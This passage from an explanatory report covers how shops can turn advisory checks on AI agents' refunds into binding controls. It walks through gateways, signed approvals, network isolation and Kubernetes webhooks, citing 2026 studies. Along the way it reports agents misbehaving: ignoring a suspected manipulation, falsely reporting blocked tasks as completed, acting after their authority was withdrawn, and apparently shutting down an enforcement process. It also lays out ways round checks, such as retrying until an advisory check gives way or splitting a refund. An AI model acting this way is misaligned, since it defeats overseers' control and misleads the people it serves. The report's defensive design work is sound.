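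The gates also seemed to help a stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. Reddy and colleagues ran this test only once and treat the result as suggestive. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which the gates intervened.

In the same airline tasks, Sankar and colleagues' guard raised success by only 2.4 points. Their models already solved 68.8 per cent of these tasks without a guard, so they probably made fewer of the irreversible mistakes that blocking can prevent.

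#### The verdict or the second look

A refusal also makes the agent reconsider, and part of any gain might come from this second look, whether or not the check's verdict is correct. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this by comparing a check called JevAct with a placebo. JevAct discards a suspicious action and asks the agent for a new proposal, while the placebo sends back every proposed change once without examining it.

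On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50 per cent without a check, 50 per cent with the placebo and 72 per cent with JevAct, so the verdicts mattered for this model. These figures come from one attempt per task, but a repeat with three attempts and a different simulated customer gave a similar pattern. The verdicts apparently made no difference for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 32 to 42 per cent with either the placebo or JevAct.

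JevAct sends a proposed change back at most twice and then lets the next proposal run unchecked, so its check is not binding. This limit keeps a mistaken check from stopping the agent permanently, but it also means the shop's agent would get the $620 refund through by proposing it three times. To keep its rule binding, the shop would have to keep refusing the refund and pass the case to a person.

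### Does enforcement change what agents attempt?

An agent that knows it will be refused might stop trying. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for such an effect in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked with simulated tools in six fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and received requests for data that they were not supposed to access. Each request ran in three modes:

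- Without monitoring, every call went through.
- With silent observation, software recorded forbidden calls but let them through.
- With enforcement, the software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output.

Under ordinary instructions, each model had about 250 runs in each mode. The share of runs without any forbidden attempt differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between no monitoring and enforcement, and no model's difference was larger than chance could explain. Cartagena and Teixeira detected no deterrent effect, but they note that they might have missed one smaller than about 10 to 13 points.

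The experiment's design made it almost impossible to detect agents learning from refusals, so the result does not show that they fail to learn. The models were not told about the enforcement and could discover it only when a call was refused. A run counted as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt, so nothing a model did after the refusal could change the result. Sankar and colleagues' agents made 983 blocked calls when refusals gave no explanation and 719 when they did, which suggests that the content of a refusal does affect later attempts.

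Enforcement reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data. The share fell for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. Some of this reduction may come from the removal of personal data rather than from the blocking.

Instructions had a much clearer effect on attempts. When the prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, the share of runs with a forbidden attempt fell for every model. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 69 to 27 per cent.

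One of Claude's runs suggests that an agent may behave less carefully when it expects a check. In its written reasoning, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it, but decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It tried to retrieve four secret credentials, and the enforcement software blocked the attempts. Without enforcement, the tools would have returned the credentials. A single run can't show how common this behavior is, but the possibility is a reason not to tell an agent about controls that don't exist.

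Cartagena and Teixeira leave for later work the question of how models behave after a refusal. Their preliminary observation is that some models stop, while others keep trying through different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported completing a task that enforcement had blocked. If this happened at the shop, a customer would be expecting $620 that the payments server never sent.

### Error rates after blocking begins

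While a new check only logs its verdicts, the agent receives the normal result of every call, including those the check would have refused. Once the check starts blocking, the agent receives refusals and proposes other calls, which are not in the trial log. Ray therefore separates two problems. If the check does not influence what the agent proposes, its error rates can be measured from recorded calls. If blocking changes later proposals, the recorded calls may not be enough to predict how many violations the check will miss or how many compliant calls it will block.

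Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge misses 10 per cent of forbidden messages. In a trial without blocking, the agent proposes 100 forbidden messages and the judge misses ten. When blocking begins, the agent rewords and resends half of the messages that the judge refuses:

| Round | Proposed | Missed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Second attempt | 45 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
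| Third attempt | about 20 | about 2 | about 18 |

If this continues, about 18 of the original 100 messages get out instead of ten, although the judge still misses only one proposal in ten. The judge's error rate also rises if the new wording looks more innocent. The $500 rule doesn't have this weakness, because comparing two numbers has the same result however often the agent tries. Repeated attempts waste time but pay nothing out, unless the agent splits the request into two refunds of $400.

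A mistaken refusal can also lead to others. In DTap's medical tasks, Sankar and colleagues' guard refused to let agents register a patient, and most of their later calls failed because the patient did not exist. The guard stopped 36,511 calls in the legitimate medical tasks, more than twice as many as in the six other fields combined. The share of tasks completed fell from 45.9 to 0.3 per cent. In a trial without blocking, the registrations would have gone through and many of the later calls would have been valid, so the log would have shown little sign of this drop.

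Feedback can also help the operator. After one refusal, an agent may learn to ask for the customer's confirmation and so propose fewer forbidden changes. The shop can find out whether this happens only by testing with blocking switched on, for example in a test account. It should count outcomes per customer as well as per call, because counting only calls makes five refusals of one refund look like five successes for the check, even if the customer was entitled to the money.

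### Needless refusals

A check that repeatedly blocks legitimate refunds gives the shop's employees a reason to weaken it or switch it off. None of these experiments measured that reaction, because they used simulated customers and had no employees who could change the rules. The development of JevAct offers a small example, though, of people loosening a check that flagged actions too often.

For the airline tasks, a language model turned the written policy into 86 questions for JevAct's judge, such as whether the customer had confirmed a cancellation. The developers then dropped 17 questions on which the judge confidently reported a violation in more than 10 per cent of a tool's recorded calls. This filter did not use information about which calls were wrong, so it would remove sound rules that agents often break as well as badly worded questions.

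JevAct's developers had stronger evidence for another change, switching off a check on agents that give up or pass the customer to a person. In the airline tasks, the check flagged 26 per cent of such hand-offs in conversations that otherwise succeeded.

A more careful way to decide which rules to loosen is to compare each block with the correct solution, as Reddy and colleagues did. Their five candidate gates blocked 320 calls, and about 80 per cent of those blocks were right. The cancellation gate was never wrong, while the baggage gate made 40 of the 63 mistakes. An operator who had only the overall average might have relaxed all five gates or none. The shop could likewise have an employee review a sample of refusals under each rule, so that a faulty rule about delivery addresses, say, does not lead anyone to raise the $500 limit.

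## How can an advisory check be made binding?

To make `check_refund` binding, the shop has to prevent the model from skipping the check or acting against its verdict. It can do this by giving the check control over something every refund needs: a credential that the payment provider accepts, the server that makes the payment, the network connection to that server, or the harness that forwards the call.

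### The gateway holds the payment credential

The shop can remove the payment key from the agent's machine and keep it in a gateway. The $620 laptop refund then takes these steps:

1. The model calls the refund tool, and the harness sends the request to the gateway without a payment key.
2. The gateway applies both refund rules, finds no manager's approval and refuses. The provider receives nothing.
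3. A manager approves the refund in the shop's own system, and the agent repeats the call.
4. The gateway applies the rules again, adds the key and sends the request to the provider.

If the agent contacts the provider directly from its shell, the provider rejects the request because the agent has no key. The agent also cannot check one amount and pay another, because the gateway checks the request it is about to send.

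*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) warns that if agents or the software around them keep valid credentials, they can bypass the check. It proposes sending agents' changes through a broker, the only component on that route with the credentials to make them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* likewise recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds credentials to outgoing requests.

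However, a proxy that added the key to every request would keep the key secret but still let through any refund the agent requested. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested how well such a design keeps credentials secret, using a product from their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the credential was neither in the code's environment nor in the request it prepared. Requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive contained no credential.

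All 16 of the vendor's tests had the expected security outcome, but the set is small, and none tested whether the product refuses a harmful request. Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent without the secret can still carry out a destructive operation that the connection permits. The shop's gateway therefore has to apply the refund rules before it adds the key.

The shop should also cancel the old key and give the gateway a new one. Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where copies of a key may remain.

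### The payments server demands a signed approval

If the shop controls the payments server, the server can reject every refund that arrives without proof of approval. The proof can be a short record that a separate approval service signs:

```
customer:   1187
amount:     620.00 USD
expires:    10:16
number:     7f3a9c
signature:  (computed from the four lines above)
```

The approval service computes the signature with a secret key. The agent carries the record to the payments server but cannot change a line without invalidating the signature. The refund goes through like this:

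1. The model asks for approval to refund $620 to customer 1187.
2. The approval service finds that no manager has approved the refund. It returns a refusal and signs nothing.
3. A manager approves the refund, the model asks again, and the service returns the signed record.
4. The model calls the refund tool with the record attached.
5. The payments server verifies the signature, compares the customer and amount with the request, and checks the time.
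6. It marks the number as used and pays.

If the model departs from these steps, the payments server rejects the refund:

| What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| $620 for customer 1187 at 10:05, with the record above | Paid |
| The same refund without a record | Rejected: no approval |
| $620 with a record for $480 | Rejected: the amounts differ |
| $620 with a record in which someone has changed $480 to $620 | Rejected: the signature is invalid |
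| $620 for customer 2240, with the record above | Rejected: the customers differ |
| The first refund, sent at 10:21 instead | Rejected: the approval has expired |
| The first refund, sent a second time | Rejected: the number has been used |

Small refunds need a record too, but the approval service can sign refunds of up to $500 without a manager. It has to count unused approvals toward the daily limit, or two agents could together exceed it.

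The payments server must check that the number is unused and record it in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this for signed user messages with a database operation that stores a number only if it is not already there. The server can delete a number once the approval it belongs to has expired.

#### What an approval should name

*When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) warns services against accepting an approval merely because the caller has one, and recommends tying each approval to the requester, the approver's authority, the resource, the action, the recipient, the purpose and an expiry time. This advice is based on observed attacks, not on tests of the defence. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) uses a single hash, a short fingerprint of data, to tie an approval to the employee, the task, the support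 ticket and the exact arguments. Because the hash includes the ticket, an agent could not use an approval for a laptop to pay the same customer $620 for a television.

The approval service can also check where a call's arguments came from. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine issues a token for each permitted call, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. The policy can allow a payment to a recipient the user named and reject one to a recipient that appeared only in a document the agent read.

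#### Lost replies and second approvals

A single-use number prevents the agent from using one approval twice, but not from getting a second approval for the same refund. Suppose the payments server pays a customer $450 and its reply gets lost. The agent assumes the refund failed and requests approval again. The approval service signs a new record with a new number, and the customer receives a total of $900, which is within the daily limit.

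In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat a request in this way. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost reply and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent.

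The system built by Xu and colleagues keeps a permanent record of the user's decision and the number of times the agent may act on it. A repeated request leads back to the existing record, and every retry has the same identifier. If the payment service has already completed a refund with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Xu and colleagues interrupted the system at 12 points in 12,000 test runs and found no duplicate effects, but duplicates did occur when they used a service that ignored the identifier.

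Another version kept the approval on a server and gave the agent only a reference to it, with the same protection against duplicates. So if the approval service and the payments server can share a database, the shop could look up approvals there instead of using signatures. Signed records are more useful when different organisations run the two services.

#### Which failures remain

A signed approval removes three of the four failures of voluntary checking and limits the fourth:

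| Failure | Result with a signed approval |
|---|---|
| The model does not ask | It has no approval, so the server rejects the refund |
| The model asks about a different refund | The approval does not match the request |
| The model ignores a refusal | A refusal comes without an approval |
| The facts change after the verdict | The approval keeps working until it expires |

In the earlier example, the manager withdraws approval at 10:10 because the returned laptop box was empty. If the signed record expires at 10:16, the server would still pay a refund at 10:12 but would reject one at 10:21. Giving the record a shorter lifetime reduces the time in which a withdrawn approval still works, but more approvals will expire while the agent waits for a customer's answer.

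*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when their authority changes during a task. The agents' instructions allowed them to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agents were not notified that their authority had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. They could not always have discovered this themselves, because their tools revealed only some kinds of authority change. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one task without authority and Sonnet completed none, but two smaller models still acted without authority in 15 and 10 tasks.

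The payments server can close the gap by checking the approval's current status in the same indivisible step as the payment. This is easiest when one system handles both the approval and the payment. When separate services handle them, Santos-Grueiro uses an expiring, single-use approval, but like the shop's approval, it can still be used after it has been withdrawn. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) adds a hash of the facts behind the decision, so the approval stops working if those facts change. For this to work in the shop, the payments server would have to read the warehouse's report before paying.

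### The network admits only the gateway's traffic

An agent might still find a payment key that an employee left in a file. To guard against this, the shop can let the agent's machine connect only to the gateway and make the payments server accept connections only from the gateway. A script that tries to contact the payments server directly then can't connect, even with a key. Toyoda and colleagues would call this refund "prevented", since the network blocks it without applying the refund policy. The gateway still has to check the refunds it receives against the $500 rule.

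Anthropic describes a strict version of this arrangement. The agent runs in a container (an isolated environment on a shared machine) that has no network connection. It can communicate with the outside only through a local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) connected to a proxy outside the container.

A weaker version relies only on the `HTTP_PROXY` setting to direct programs to the proxy. That setting is itself advisory, because it works only if each program reads and uses it. Anthropic notes that a common network function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, ignores the setting by default. In the container without a network, a program that ignores the setting fails to connect.

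The gateway also has to be able to read the refund request. If the agent's program encrypts the request for the provider, an ordinary proxy can forward it but cannot read the amount or add a key. The shop can avoid this by having the refund tool send its request to the gateway, which then makes its own encrypted connection to the provider. The shop also has to keep the provider off the list of sites that the agent may contact directly. If someone added the provider so that the agent could look up past payments, refund requests could also bypass the gateway.

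Hiding the refund tool from the model does not block calls to it. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) describes proxies that remove forbidden tools from the list the model receives. This saves wasted attempts, but an agent that contacts the tool server directly does not need the list. A gateway that refuses the call stops the request before it reaches the tool server. Baran, whose company Cerbos sells policy software, also warns that a gateway may read only the first part of a long request, so the shop should make sure its gateway always receives the refund amount.

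### The harness gets its configuration centrally

If the $500 rule is in a hook, the shop has to stop both the agent and the employee who runs it from removing the hook. The location of the settings therefore matters. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, for example, puts the settings for Claude Code's sandbox and confirmation prompts in `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the project directory. The sandbox does not cover the agent's editing tools, so the agent could change that file unless another control protects it.

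The shop's administrator should therefore install the hook in Claude Code's organisation-wide settings and keep its script and the $500 threshold where neither the employee's account nor the agent can change them.

Keycard's *Control Tool Calls* describes a Claude Code hook whose policy the user can still change. In its example, the policy forbids deleting a dashboard. The user asks the agent to change the policy to allow deletions after a confirmation prompt, the agent proposes the edit, and the user approves it. The new rule applies from the next tool call.

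That may suit a developer who wants protection from accidents. In the shop, however, the employee who is subject to the $500 rule could remove it. Keycard says it will soon let organisations set a policy that users can only make stricter. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) has a similar design, in which the owner of the data sets the maximum permissions and the agent's builder can only reduce them.

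Central configuration covers only the harness that the administrator controls. An employee might install another agent that does not load the hook. But if the payment key is in the gateway, that agent cannot pay refunds without passing the same check.

### One Kubernetes webhook, two modes

The Kubernetes version of Munirathinam's Recuse Signal can either warn an agent or refuse its request, and it runs the same check at the same place in both modes. In Kubernetes, requests to create, change or delete something go to a central API server. An operator can register a webhook, a separate program that the API server calls before saving the change.

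According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the webhook's reply has an `allowed` field, which is either true or false, and can include warnings in both cases. In Munirathinam's warn mode, the webhook sets `allowed` to true and adds the notice as a warning. In deny mode, it sets `allowed` to false and returns the same notice. Munirathinam confirmed that both modes worked on a test cluster.

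The API server requests the verdict in both modes, so the agent cannot skip the check while the webhook is working. In warn mode, the agent decides only how to respond to the verdict. With `check_refund`, the agent also decides whether to request one, so changing the answer from "allowed" to "refused" would not make the check binding.

Even in deny mode, a request can go through unchecked, because Munirathinam set the webhook to fail open so that a fault in it could not halt the cluster. If the webhook crashes or takes too long to answer, the API server processes the request without a refusal or a warning. Failing open is reasonable when the webhook only issues warnings, but an operator who relies on it to refuse requests should have the API server reject them when the webhook does not respond.

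The webhook does not receive read requests, so an agent that is not allowed to create a program could still read the cluster's stored passwords if its account has permission. Munirathinam notes that a different type of webhook could cover reads, but Amazon's hosted version of Kubernetes does not offer it.

An operator can also create a gap when choosing which requests the webhook receives. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if the choice depends on an object's labels, users can skip the check by changing them.

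### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

All these arrangements fail if the agent can change the check. An agent with a shell can generally do whatever its operating-system account allows. If the approval service runs under the same account, the agent could stop the service, edit its rules, or read the signing key and sign its own approvals. Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls* reports an unverified claim by the vendor, Jozu, that an agent in testing shut down an enforcement process it could access.

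Baran reports that a standard from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, requires the decision point to be isolated from the agent's environment. A separate account is the simplest form of isolation, and a container or a separate machine gives more protection. Anthropic notes that containers share the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let an agent escape.

The signing key needs the same isolation as the service. The prototype in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) never sends its signing key to the agent, but Wang acknowledges a gap in how the pilot stored the key on disk.

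The manager's approval must also reach the approval service by a route the agent cannot imitate. If the agent could report the approval, a false line in a support ticket would be enough to obtain a valid signature. Stevens requires the employee to sign in again shortly before approving and checks that the sign-in belongs to the right person.

### Limits of a binding check

**Broad or stolen credentials.** The gateway's key may permit much more than refunds. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of an over-privileged connection at 20 out of 25, and at 15 after they moved credentials out of the agent's reach. These scores are their own judgment, but it makes sense that much of the danger remained, because storing a key elsewhere does not reduce its permissions. The shop should ask the provider for a key that can only issue refunds. Someone who steals that key can still issue refunds without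 the shop's gateway checking them. If someone steals a manager's login, the approval service may sign fraudulent refunds that pass every later check.

The software adds very little delay, with Xu and colleagues' system taking 0.92 milliseconds on average to issue an approval and record its use. Waiting for a person takes much longer. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says that requiring approval for every action involving live systems makes agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends letting routine reads run automatically and keeping human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. The shop's $500 threshold has a similar purpose.

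An agent can keep working after a refusal if it has a permitted alternative. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed software bugs and tried to publish the fixes after losing permission to publish. A server that ignored the withdrawal published all 12 unauthorised releases by the three strongest models, while one that checked the permission published none. In 11 of 12 trials with the check, the agents then published to a test area, as their instructions allowed.

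A binding check that fails closed can stop legitimate work when it is unavailable. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, gives learners a Kubernetes cluster that rejects changes because it cannot reach its webhook. One accepted repair is to make the webhook fail open, which restores service but removes the guarantee that every change is checked. Outshift by Cisco's *The dark side of Kubernetes admission webhooks* (2021) warns that a faulty webhook can bring down an entire cluster.

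Signed approvals make the shop somewhat less vulnerable to outages. If the approval service goes down at 10:05, the payments server can still verify approvals signed before then. But the server cannot pay safely if it loses its record of used numbers, because it could not recognise a repeated request.

A binding check still allows harm that the policy permits. A dishonest customer's claim of $450 for an undamaged television satisfies both of the shop's rules. If the agent describes a laptop falsely and a manager believes the description, the manager can approve a refund that the shop does not owe, and the signature will be valid.

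A permitted call can also do more than its approval describes. Wang found that tying approvals to an agent, a session and a set of arguments did not reliably stop unapproved side effects. In one scenario, the agent ran exactly the approved command to save a version of its code, but a script already in the project added another file to the saved version. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that permission to call a tool also does not settle which information the agent may put into the call.

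### When advice is the only option

The shop can make its rule binding without owning the payment provider's server by putting its own gateway in front of that server and keeping the only key there. This fails if another company runs the agent, holds the payment credential and does not let the shop change the route. The shop can then ask the provider to enforce a refund limit on that credential or ask the company to route refunds through the shop's gateway. If both refuse, `check_refund` remains advisory, though the shop could still choose not to let that agent issue refunds.

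When an agent belongs to a customer or another business, the shop cannot install a hook in the agent's harness or control what it does on other sites. The shop can still make rules binding on its own server, for example by rejecting requests from an account that sends too many.

Munirathinam points out that a server usually cannot distinguish an agent from the person whose credentials it uses. If the shop wants to admit customers but keep their agents out, blocking the account would exclude both. Until agents identify themselves reliably, the shop can only publish a notice asking them to leave.
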